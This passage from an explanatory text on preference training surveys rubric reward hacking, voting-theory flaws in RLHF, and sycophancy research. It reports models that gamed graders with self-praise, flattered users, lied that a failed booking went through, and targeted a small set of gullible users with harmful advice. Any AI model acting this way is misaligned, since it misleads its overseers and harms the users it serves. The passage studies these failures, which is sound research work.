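Graders also give higher scores to answers that include self-praise. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes policies that learned to state that their answers were correct or met the rubric. When another model regraded these answers with instructions to ignore such claims, their average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately biased the reward by adding a fixed bonus whenever an answer contained self-praise. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without the bonus and 36.1 after training with it. In a separate experiment on following instructions, self-praise reduced the model's score from 31.7 to 23.7, but its score on a general chat benchmark, where another AI model picks the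 winning answer, was unchanged.

The policy did not game the bonus in two of the eight combinations of bias and task, probably because the rewarded feature was so rare that the policy never found it. The policy exploited a bias sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers, because ordinary training was already making that feature more common.

One defence that needs little extra compute is to keep changing the scoring criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, so the policy can't rely on the same few criteria. Removing 30 to 50% of each rubric worked best.

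A better grader doesn't help if the rubric is incomplete. Even with the strong grader, Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who compared the answers without it preferred the original model. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. This is probably because most criteria check whether an answer includes something, so a model can meet more of them by making more claims, any of which could be wrong. *RubricArmor* (2026) therefore tries to find and repair faulty rubrics before training.

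Rubrics and automatic checks can also make up for each other's weaknesses. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise bad reasoning in mathematics, which a check of the final answer would miss. It also cites a study that used checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones, which worked better than either reward alone.

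## Better for whom, when people disagree?

When raters disagree, fitting one reward model to all their choices amounts to holding a vote. It can favour one answer over another even when most people prefer the second. It also captures the strength of people's preferences much less well than the number of people who hold them.

### A reward model as a voting rule

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that all raters share the same preferences and that their choices differ only by random noise. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyze the case where raters' preferences differ and the reward model has no information about who made each choice. They assume unlimited comparisons between randomly drawn answers, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. They prove that under these assumptions the scores rank answers by *Borda count*,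 a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. An answer's Borda count is roughly the share of its comparisons that it wins.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, the share of wins that the scores predict for each answer equals the share it actually gets:

Borda(y) = average over z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z))))

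Here z is an answer drawn at random from those compared. If the two sides differed, changing r(y) would make the recorded choices more probable, so r wouldn't be the best fit. The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so a higher Borda count always means a higher score.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the rule with five people who rank three colours from most to least preferred. Two people rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green.

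| Colour | Wins against red | Wins against green | Wins against blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |
| Green | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |

Red gets the highest score, although three of the five people put blue first. If the data cover each pair equally, the best-fitting scores put red 0.31 above blue and 1.55 above green. The reward model then predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, when only 40% do. If the model starts out naming each colour equally often, ideal training at b = 10 makes it say red about 95% of the time.

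Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider this result counterintuitive, but it is defensible. Two people rank blue last, and nobody ranks red last. As Halpern and colleagues explain, Borda count favours answers that nearly everyone finds acceptable over answers that only a narrow majority prefers. For a chatbot, that may mean a bland answer beats a distinctive one that some people love and others dislike.

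The effect of green is harder to defend. Without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two. Green is directly below red in all five rankings, so it could just as well be a clumsy paraphrase of the red answer. Yet adding it to the comparisons makes red win, even though nobody has changed their mind about red or blue.

Language models often produce near-duplicates, so this is a practical problem. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and others that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. The developer still has to decide how close two answers must be to count as neighbours.

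Raters can also game the rule. If the three blue supporters claimed to prefer green to red, blue would still have 6 wins, but green would have 5 and red 4. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives anyone who wants to influence the model a reason to misreport their preferences.

### When RLHF follows the majority

RLHF does respect majorities when exactly one person labels each pair of answers, a common condition that *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) assumes. Each answer then wins or loses a comparison outright, so its Borda count depends only on how many other answers it beats. An answer that beats all the others in the labels gets the highest score. If the labels are consistent with a single ranking, the reward model recovers that ranking.

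The same results hold when several people label each pair and the developer keeps only the majority's verdict. In the colour example, blue then wins two comparisons, red wins one and green wins none, so blue gets the highest score.

Xiao and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why RLHF works well in practice, since a second label for every pair would double the cost. But their guarantee applies to the labels in the dataset, and one person's label may differ from what most people would choose. Suppose we pick one of the five people afresh at random to label each pair of colours. Red always beats green, and blue beats each of the others 60% of the time. Blue gets the top score in 36% of cases and red in 40%, with a three-way tie in the rest. Blue, the majority's favourite, therefore wins less often than red, even though every dataset meets the condition.

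Developers could solve this by collecting more labels and keeping the majority's verdict, but they would then be treating a 51–49 split as unanimous. If they instead count every label separately, the guarantee no longer holds. Xiao and colleagues themselves call RLHF's agreement with majorities "largely incidental", because it depends on developers not paying for more labels.

Real reward models have a further limitation because they score all answers with the same parameters. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) finds that reward learning can contradict a consistent majority ranking even when the data cover all pairs equally. Halpern and colleagues describe another result from the same work, for a simple type of reward model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features. The best fit can give the lower score to an answer that every rater prefers, because it minimizes the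 total error over many comparisons, and getting a unanimous one wrong may add little to that total.

### Majorities that form a circle

Sometimes the majority's preferences don't form a ranking at all. Suppose three equally large groups of users rank three versions of a model:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each version therefore beats one of the others by two to one and loses to the other by the same margin. Every user's ranking is sensible, but adding up the votes produces a circular ranking.

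No reward model can fit these preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the same pattern to show why. Odds of two to one require a score gap of log 2, or 0.69. A would have to score 0.69 more than B, B 0.69 more than C, and C 0.69 more than A. The best fit gives all three the same score.

Now suppose a company offers version B and switches whenever another version beats the current one. It switches to A, then to C, then back to B. Each release wins 67% of comparisons with the one before it, but after three releases users have the model they started with.

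A series of majority wins can even leave every user with a worse model. If every group ranks a fourth version, D, immediately below C, the rankings become ABCD, BCDA and CDAB. A company that starts with C can switch to B, then to A, then to D, and each new version wins by two to one. Yet all three groups prefer C, the version they started with, to D. The company would have noticed this if it had also compared D with C.

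How often circles occur depends partly on the number of answers. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that whenever no answer beats all the others, the majority's preferences must contain a circle. If three people ranked three answers at random, a circle would occur in 1 case out of 18, and with a very large crowd it would occur about 9% of the time. Ten answers contain 120 trios, so three people ranking them at random would produce six or seven circles on average. Xiao and colleagues cite a proof that even with three raters, at least one circle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. The circle may involve only mediocre answers, though, which makes this result less worrying.

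Real people don't rank options at random, and the more they agree, the rarer circular group preferences become. Dong and colleagues tested how well a single score fits real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. When the reward model distinguished more finely between options, it lost less information, but there were more disagreements that no single score could reproduce. The total error was often lowest at a medium level of detail.

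These results are evidence that Bradley-Terry scores fit people's preferences poorly, which is more common than a true circle. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 90% prefer A to C. The majority ranks A first, B second and C third, but Bradley-Terry scores that fit the first two figures predict only 69% for the third. It is still uncertain how often true circles occur among answers from modern chatbots.

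### Choosing a policy that no other policy beats

*Nash learning from human feedback*, which Munos and others introduced in 2023, avoids the problem by not using scores. Its preference model takes two answers and predicts what share of people would choose the first. Training then aims for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any rival policy. In game theory, this is the solution to a game in which two policies compete to have their answers preferred. The solution is called a Nash equilibrium because neither side can do better by changing its strategy.

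Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that, without a KL penalty, this is the same as an existing voting rule called *maximal lotteries*. In the colour example, the policy always outputs blue. If A, B and C were three answers to a prompt instead of three versions of a model, the policy would give each answer a third of the time. Adding D would change nothing, because the policy would never give it. With a KL penalty, the policy stays closer to its starting point, as in RLHF.

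Solving such a game exactly is impractical for a language model, so developers approximate the solution by training the model against versions of itself. In controlled experiments, Maura-Rivero and colleagues found that this approach supported the majority's choice more reliably than standard RLHF did.

However, following the majority is not always fair. Without a penalty, a policy trained this way never gives the answer red, although two of the five people put red first. Xiao and colleagues consider a different goal, giving each answer in proportion to its support. If 60% of people prefer one of two answers, the model would give that answer 60% of the time. This seems reasonable for questions about favourite colours but much less so for drug doses.

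### How much people care

Counting votes also ignores how much each answer matters to people. Suppose 100 people value two answers, X and Y, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| People | Value of X | Value of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.70 |

Y is nearly twice as good as X on average. But if everyone always picks the answer they value more, X wins 60% of the votes, and both RLHF and Nash learning favour X.

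Votes can reflect how strongly people prefer an option if those with weak preferences sometimes pick the other one. Suppose each person's choices instead follow a Bradley-Terry curve of steepness 5, so that someone who values X more than Y by d picks X with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−5d)). The 60 people who slightly prefer X pick it only 62% of the time, while the other 40 pick Y more than 99% of the time. X gets 38% of the votes, so Y wins. With these values, Y wins whenever the steepness is below about 16.

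Even then, the votes don't show how much better Y is. X would also get 38% if all 100 people valued Y just 0.10 more than X, but the average gap here is 0.34. Halpern and colleagues explain that because the curve isn't a straight line, vote shares alone can't reliably identify the answer with the highest average value.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much people can lose as a result. They define a training method's *distortion* as

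distortion = (highest average value any allowed policy could achieve) / (average value of the policy the method produces)

for whichever population makes this ratio largest. A distortion of 2 means that people may get only half the value they could have had.

Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose the steepness is 5 and one person in five values answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. Everyone else values A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. A gets 50% of the votes against each other answer, because the first group chooses it almost every time and the rest still choose it fairly often. All the answers are tied, so the votes don't show that A is worth 0.20 on average and the other answers 0.08. A method that uses only these votes has to guess which answer is best, and if there are many answers, it will almost certainly miss A.

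Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

F = (s / 2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s))

where s is the steepness. At s = 5, F is 2.53. These are the limits for the two methods:

| Method | Policy can move any distance | Policy must stay near the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | F | F |
| RLHF or DPO | at most F², and at least about s when s is large | can grow exponentially with s |

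For example, Gölz and colleagues suppose that people pick their least favourite answer over their favourite 1% of the time, which makes s about 4.6. The guarantee is then 2.34 for Nash learning and about 5.5 for RLHF with no limit on movement.

The proof for Nash learning uses a linear limit on a person's chance of choosing one answer over another. At s = 5, the chance of choosing answer x over answer y is at most 0.5 + 1.25 × (value of x) − 0.493 × (value of y). Because this limit is linear, it also holds for averages over people and answers. The policy from Nash learning wins at least half its comparisons against the policy with the highest average value, so 1.25 times its average value must be at least 0.493 times the highest average value. The highest average value is therefore at most 1.25 / 0.493, or about 2.53, times that of the Nash learning policy.

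### The exponential loss and a reply

RLHF's exponential loss comes from an extreme case. Suppose s is 10 and nearly everyone values answer C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. Two people in 10,000 value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. The comparison data contain C 25,000 times as often as A or B, but the reference policy almost never gives C and splits its answers evenly between A and B.

The data rarely compare A and B directly, so their scores depend on how they do against C, and both nearly always lose. B's two enthusiasts choose it over C almost every time, which raises its share of wins to 0.0245%, compared with 0.0223% for A, so the reward model scores B higher. The policy can't make C common without moving too far from the reference policy, so it switches almost entirely to B. The average value is then 0.0002, whereas always giving A would have achieved 0.1, 500 times as much. Nash learning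 would avoid this mistake because it uses the direct comparison, in which 73% of people prefer A.

Gölz and colleagues noted that this example depends on a large mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the reference policy gives, and left open what happens without that mismatch. Haghtalab and three new co-authors answered the question in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney et al., 2026). They study RLHF with *reward clipping*, which limits how extreme a score can be, and find that the mismatch causes the exponential loss and that disagreement among users isn't enough to produce it.

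In a representative case, the distortion grows roughly in proportion to s × m, where m is an upper limit on the natural logarithm of the ratio between how often an answer appears in the comparison data and how often the reference policy produces it. If no answer is more than ten times as common in one as in the other, m is 2.3, and if the limit is a thousand times, m is 6.9. If the frequencies match exactly, the distortion is proportional to s, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes in its plain-language summary that RLHF doesn't usually fail just because users have diverse preferences.

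It is therefore better to have people compare answers drawn from the reference policy itself, but many developers don't. Olmo 3's developers, for example, took many of their pairs from a pool of other companies' and researchers' models. The mismatch can then be very large, because the probability of a long answer can differ enormously between models. If one model gives each token of a 200-token answer twice the probability that another does, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the answer's two probabilities is about 139. A bound proportional to that number guarantees little, although the actual loss may be far smaller, since two models can express the same content in different words.

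Low distortion also doesn't show who gains and who loses, because it concerns only the average. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. Even the average makes sense only if one person's 0.6 means the same as another's, and no set of comparisons can test that assumption.

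### Whose preferences count

A reward model gives equal weight to every comparison, so a contractor who labels 5,000 pairs has 500 times as much influence as a user who labels ten, and people who never give feedback have none. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists culture, expertise, demographics and the design of the rating page among the things that affect judgements. Much of the early evidence about preference training therefore reflects the judgements of narrow groups, such as InstructGPT's few dozen contractors.

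Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that trains a college admissions assistant on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, which helps low-income US students pay for college. RLHF therefore makes the assistant mention the grant less often, which helps most users slightly but greatly harms the students who need it.

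Recruiting raters who better represent all applicants would reduce the problem but might not solve it, because students who need the grant could still be a minority. Including the student's income in the prompt would help more. The reward model could then learn that information about grants is valuable to some students and not to others, instead of applying the majority's preference to everyone.

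Often the developer doesn't know which missing fact explains the disagreement. For such cases, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that raters disagreed or followed different instructions. The team tested this on Anthropic's combined helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and the reward model detected the conflict between the two goals without labels identifying it. When the team ranked answers by the low end of their ranges, the reward model became much less likely to prefer answers in which a user had tricked a chatbot into helping with something harmful.

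Asking each person slightly more can also help. With one comparison per person, a population that doesn't care looks the same as one split evenly between two groups with strong opposing preferences, since both produce a 50–50 vote. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to work out what types of people there are and how common each is, if their preferences have a fairly simple structure. The time someone takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

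Developers who know that groups differ can train several reward models. They can then show users more than one answer, let each user choose a policy, or alternate between policies so that every group's preferred answers appear some of the time. They can also estimate a separate reward for each user from a few of their choices. Halpern and colleagues warn that such personalisation may narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views.

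Personalisation suits differences in taste, but raters also disagree because some of them are wrong. Suppose four in five raters prefer a warm but dangerous answer about warfarin and ibuprofen, and the fifth, a pharmacist, rejects it. The dangerous answer wins the vote. A separate reward for each user would do no better, because the people who can't tell that the answer is dangerous would still get it. The pharmacist should have more say than the others about the drugs, but not about the tone.

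## Is what people prefer good for them?

What people prefer is often good for them, but they usually judge an answer before they have seen its consequences. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to quit a job knows at once whether the reply was encouraging, but may need a year to find out whether it was good advice. Preference training mostly rewards the early judgement. Several experiments have measured how much that judgement can conflict with people's interests, and researchers disagree about what a model should serve instead.

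### An update that users liked

The sycophantic version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 is a well-documented commercial case. The company finished the rollout on a Friday. By Sunday the model was clearly not behaving as intended, and that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

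Besides the new reward based on users' clicks, the update made better use of the model's memory of each user and of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and gives no figures for how much each change contributed.

No test in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Automated tests covered areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, and the safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI now says it was wrong to trust the favourable user trial over its expert testers' unease.

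The company has since promised to let problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a release even when the metrics look good. It is also adding sycophancy tests to the release process and planning an early trial for volunteers. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from earlier that week, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That should identify users who feel let down a month later, but not those who are still grateful for advice that harmed them.

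### How often models take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested 11 models on personal questions with no answer key. An AI judge marked whether each reply explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. The table gives the share of endorsements among replies that took a clear position.

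| Prompts | Average of the models | People |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | 87% | 39% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors the community judged to be in the wrong | 51% | 0%, by selection |
| 6,560 statements describing possibly harmful actions | 47% | no comparison |

The paper's headline finding is that AI endorsed users' actions "49% more often than humans". That figure is almost certainly the average of three gaps in percentage points (48, 51 and 47), though readers can easily take it for a ratio. On advice requests, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models 87%, or 2.2 times as often. A 49% relative increase would have put the models at only 58%. The other two gaps are measured from a human rate treated as zero, in one case because the researchers picked posts that the community had condemned.

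The rate also leaves out most replies. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), gives the counts for advice requests. Between 57% and 86% of each model's replies were neutral or endorsed the user only implicitly, and the main measure excludes them because human annotators couldn't reliably tell those two categories apart. When every reply is counted, the models explicitly endorsed the user about 25% of the time, and people did so about 12% of the time. The models still did so about twice as often, but the gap is 13 percentage points instead of 48, and two of the 11 models explicitly endorsed users about as rarely as people did.

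### What flattering advice does

The more important part of the paper is a set of three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being someone in a dispute whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either backed or criticised that person. In the third, participants described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight turns. They then rated how right they had been, and how willing they were to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour, on scales from 1 to 7. These are the differences between people who got the flattering replies and people who got the critical ones:

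| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Some participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

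Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they also trusted the flattering model 8 to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. Training on those ratings would favour the kind of replies that made people less willing to apologise.

A friendlier tone did not change how much flattering replies influenced people's judgement. Participants trusted a reply less when a label led them to think an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. They also seemed not to notice the flattery, perhaps because models often phrase it in neutral, academic language. In an example from Stanford University (2026), a user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model called this unconventional, but said it seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.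 Flattering replies were also less likely to mention how the other person might see things, which may partly explain their influence.

A serious limitation of the experiments is that they had no neutral condition. In the live chat, the flattering model had instructions to treat the user's conduct as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other had instructions to treat it as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The differences in the results therefore combine the effects of flattery and condemnation. People would be expected to prefer the model that didn't condemn them, and they might have liked a balanced one just as much. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often read neutral replies as approval.

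The live chat also deliberately used conflicts in which either side might have a case, so some participants who became surer of themselves may have had good reason. The imagined disputes are better evidence of distorted judgement, but they used Reddit users' verdicts as the standard. All three experiments measured intentions immediately afterwards, and nobody checked who actually apologised.

In July 2026 *Science* published a letter by Shaoshuai Meng, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, which accepted the causal finding but questioned the method and interpretation. The reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, concedes that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same system as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. The original study compared AI with strangers who had no stake in the dispute.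 Nobody has measured whether close friends would agree more or less than strangers do.

### Weeks and months later

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 US adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. The sycophantic AI made dealing with people feel more effortful and less satisfying. The prompts focused on situations in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the result may not apply to everyday use.

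Evidence over longer periods is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with the chatbots predicted lower well-being, apparently because those users spent less time with people. But users chose whether to use a companion, so loneliness or some other trouble may have caused both the companionship and the lower well-being. The researchers corrected statistically for the 63% who didn't take the second survey, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why people left.

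Ratings from real users show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values. Even the most common kind, distorted beliefs, was severe in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual.

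A few of these users later regretted sending personal messages that Claude had written for them. They came back to say that the words weren't theirs and that they should have trusted their own intuition. Most conversations don't show what happened afterward, so the study mainly measures risk, not harm. Sharma, McCain and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings may also reflect a lasting human wish to let someone else decide.

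### Training on users' clicks

None of those studies trained a model on the feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did, using simulated users, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round, another AI model played the users and rated the replies, and the researchers trained Llama on the best- and worst-rated ones. They used KTO, a training method that needs only ratings of single answers, such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down, whereas DPO needs pairs of answers.

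They built four settings, and a different kind of harmful behaviour emerged in each:

- Users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. It learned to encourage them.
- A booking assistant's tool failed, but users couldn't see the error. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk users out of the trip.
- Users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking, and the simulation gave them a good experience if they did. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
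- Users asked political questions that revealed their views. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, however extreme the views were.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, developed them too.

The team then made only 2% of the therapy chatbot's users likely to reward bad advice. The chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and gave them bad advice, while still giving everyone else sound advice. This happened even when the descriptions didn't call those users gullible.

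To earn approval, a reply only has to please the person receiving it. Suppose 98% of users approve of sound advice 70% of the time. The other 2% approve of it 20% of the time, but approve of encouragement to drink 90% of the time. Giving everyone sound advice earns 69.0% approval. Giving sound advice to the majority and encouragement to drink to the rest earns 70.4%, so a developer who looked only at the average would see a small improvement.

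Paid raters are less exposed to this because the model usually has no information about them and can exploit only weaknesses that many of them share.

The remedies Williams and colleagues tried helped only partly. In the therapy setting, adding ordinary safety data improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when that data made up 75% of the training examples. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training often reduced the harm. It stopped the booking assistant from lying, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead, which was harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no difference between the harmful models and the original.

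Real users may behave differently from the simulated ones. The researchers wrote the simulations so that harmful replies could earn approval, and they admit that the setting with risky choices was unrealistic. Commercial developers also combine clicks with other rewards. The experiment shows what a model will learn if some users approve of harmful replies and clicks are the only reward, but not how many real users would approve.

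### Judging with hindsight

One response is to ask for the judgement later. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), simulated customers asked a shopping chatbot about three products, decided whether to buy one, and then compared the service they had received from two versions of the chatbot. They made this comparison straight after deciding under ordinary feedback, but only after learning how the purchase had turned out under *hindsight* feedback. An AI model supplied both the outcomes and the judgements, because letting real people make bad purchases for the sake of training would be costly and unfair to them.

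The team scored each decision, with 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature the customer needed. The score for buying a suitable product was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. If a customer needs an 8K television and the cheapest one costs $800, buying it scores 1 and buying a $1,000 one scores 0.8.

As training with immediate feedback went on, satisfaction rose but the value of the decisions fell. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With hindsight feedback, both rose.

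Two hundred people then each used one of the finished chatbots and rated it twice, before and after learning whether the product met their needs.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choices to return the item | 64% | 23% |

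The two chatbots are almost tied in the first row, so a user trial that measured only that would have shown little difference between them. The −0.16 is worse than the 0 that customers would have scored by buying nothing.

Hindsight works here because the chatbot no longer benefits from raising false hopes. When customers rate a chatbot on what they expect from a purchase, it can earn a better rating by inflating their expectations. In RLHS, the simulator predicts the consequences of a purchase without access to what the chatbot said about the product. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator therefore wouldn't reward deception. They seem right about deception, but a chatbot could still gain by steering customers towards products that the simulator overrates.

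Shopping is also an easy case, because each participant had a definite requirement and the outcome was known at once. Advice about medicines or marriages has uncertain and delayed effects. Suppose three in 100 simulated patients who take ibuprofen with warfarin have a serious bleed, and each of 100 raters sees one patient's outcome. Ninety-seven raters see a man whose back feels better, and they may well prefer the warm answer that told him to go ahead. A reward model fitted to the raters' choices would then score that answer about 3.5 points higher, however severe the three bleeds were. Raters would need to see the whole range of outcomes, with their probabilities.

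### Which preferences?

These studies compare what people prefer at one moment with what they would prefer under some other condition, and that condition differs between studies. Suppose a woman doesn't invite her brother to a party, he is upset, and she asks a chatbot whether she did anything wrong.

Her *expressed* preference is the answer she clicks on, which says that she was entitled to keep the party small.

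Her *informed* preference is the one she would have if she knew the relevant facts. If she learned that her brother thought she was ashamed of him, she might prefer an answer that suggested calling him. Hindsight feedback is meant to get closer to preferences of this kind.

Her *reflective* preference is the one she would stand by after thinking about what matters to her. She might decide she wants an adviser who tells her when she has hurt someone, even though she dislikes hearing it. The users who regretted sending Claude's messages seem to have rejected, on reflection, what they wanted earlier.

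The model may also have shaped her preferences. After a year with a flattering assistant, she may sincerely want one that always takes her side, even when she knows all the facts. Her satisfaction is then poor evidence that the assistant is good for her, because the assistant has changed the standard she judges it by. What she wanted a year ago doesn't settle the question either, since people also change for good reasons, such as hearing a sound argument.

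*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues that these distinctions can't be drawn from preferences alone. Economists have proposed to "launder" preferences by correcting for bias, or to exclude choices people make under conditions such as addiction. But someone has to decide what counts as a bias, which facts are relevant and which conditions disqualify a choice, and they can't work this out from a list of the woman's choices. Such corrections therefore bring in a view about what is good for people, though they appear only to clean up the data.

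### Standards that fit a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the fullest argument against treating preferences as the final standard. They challenge four linked assumptions: that people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that one serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

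The first problem is that people's choices don't always match their preferences. The Bradley-Terry model and its relatives treat people's mistakes as random, but real mistakes are systematic, as when people weigh losses more heavily than gains. Choices alone can't reveal these mistakes, because someone who picks A over B may prefer A, or may prefer B and have chosen badly.

A single scale of utility also assumes that people can compare everything. Someone may be unable to rank a career abroad against living near ageing parents. A reward model trained on an even split of such people's choices will give the two options equal scores, and then predict that most of them would choose the career abroad if it paid slightly more. But most might remain just as torn, because they value the two things in different ways. Tan and colleagues argue that people in such cases often construct a preference by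 working out how their values apply, so there may be no existing preference for the model to learn.

Preferences also change over time and between contexts. A person may want praise from a friend and criticism from an editor, and a general-purpose assistant can't serve both wishes with one fixed ranking. Tan and colleagues accept that learning a reward from people's choices can work well for narrow tasks in which people are willing to judge everything on one scale. For general assistants, they propose standards suited to the assistant's social role, negotiated with the help of everyone who has a stake in that role.

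An editor should point out a weak argument even if the writer would enjoy praise more. A general assistant should help people with their own aims, within limits that protect them and others. On this view, the April 2025 version of GPT-4o failed at its job even though users clicked thumbs-up on its responses. OpenAI's public standard for the role, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy, but the company hadn't made the release depend on meeting it.

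Even the woman's fully reflective preferences might give too little weight to her brother, who isn't part of the conversation. Roles also help with this problem, because professional standards commonly include duties to people other than the client.

The proposal's weakness is that most roles for AI are new. Doctors and editors have had a long time to work out what they owe people, but nobody has settled what makes a good AI companion. When people disagree about the role, they will also disagree about the standard, as the exchange in *Science* about the right human baseline illustrates.

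### Richer accounts of value

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, drawn from work that cites four influential papers. Most of the 94 never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a substitute. Smart and colleagues fear that, as AI judges replace human raters, people will have fewer ways to contest the values that models learn. The sample stops in 2024, so the review may miss more recent changes, and its findings depend on the reviewers' own reading of each paper.

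Edelman and colleagues propose *thick models of value*. A preference records only that someone ranks one thing above another. A thick model would also represent why, for instance that a person values health so they can be there for their children. It should distinguish lasting values from cravings, represent values that people hold collectively, and apply values to situations that nobody foresaw. In one of their examples, a user asks about health, and the assistant works out that the user wants vitality and joy more than the longest possible life.

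They also criticize written principles, which some developers use to train AI judges. A principle such as "be respectful" doesn't include the purpose of respect, so a judge may apply it wrongly in a new case. They give the example of AI moderators that ban members of minorities for using reclaimed slurs.

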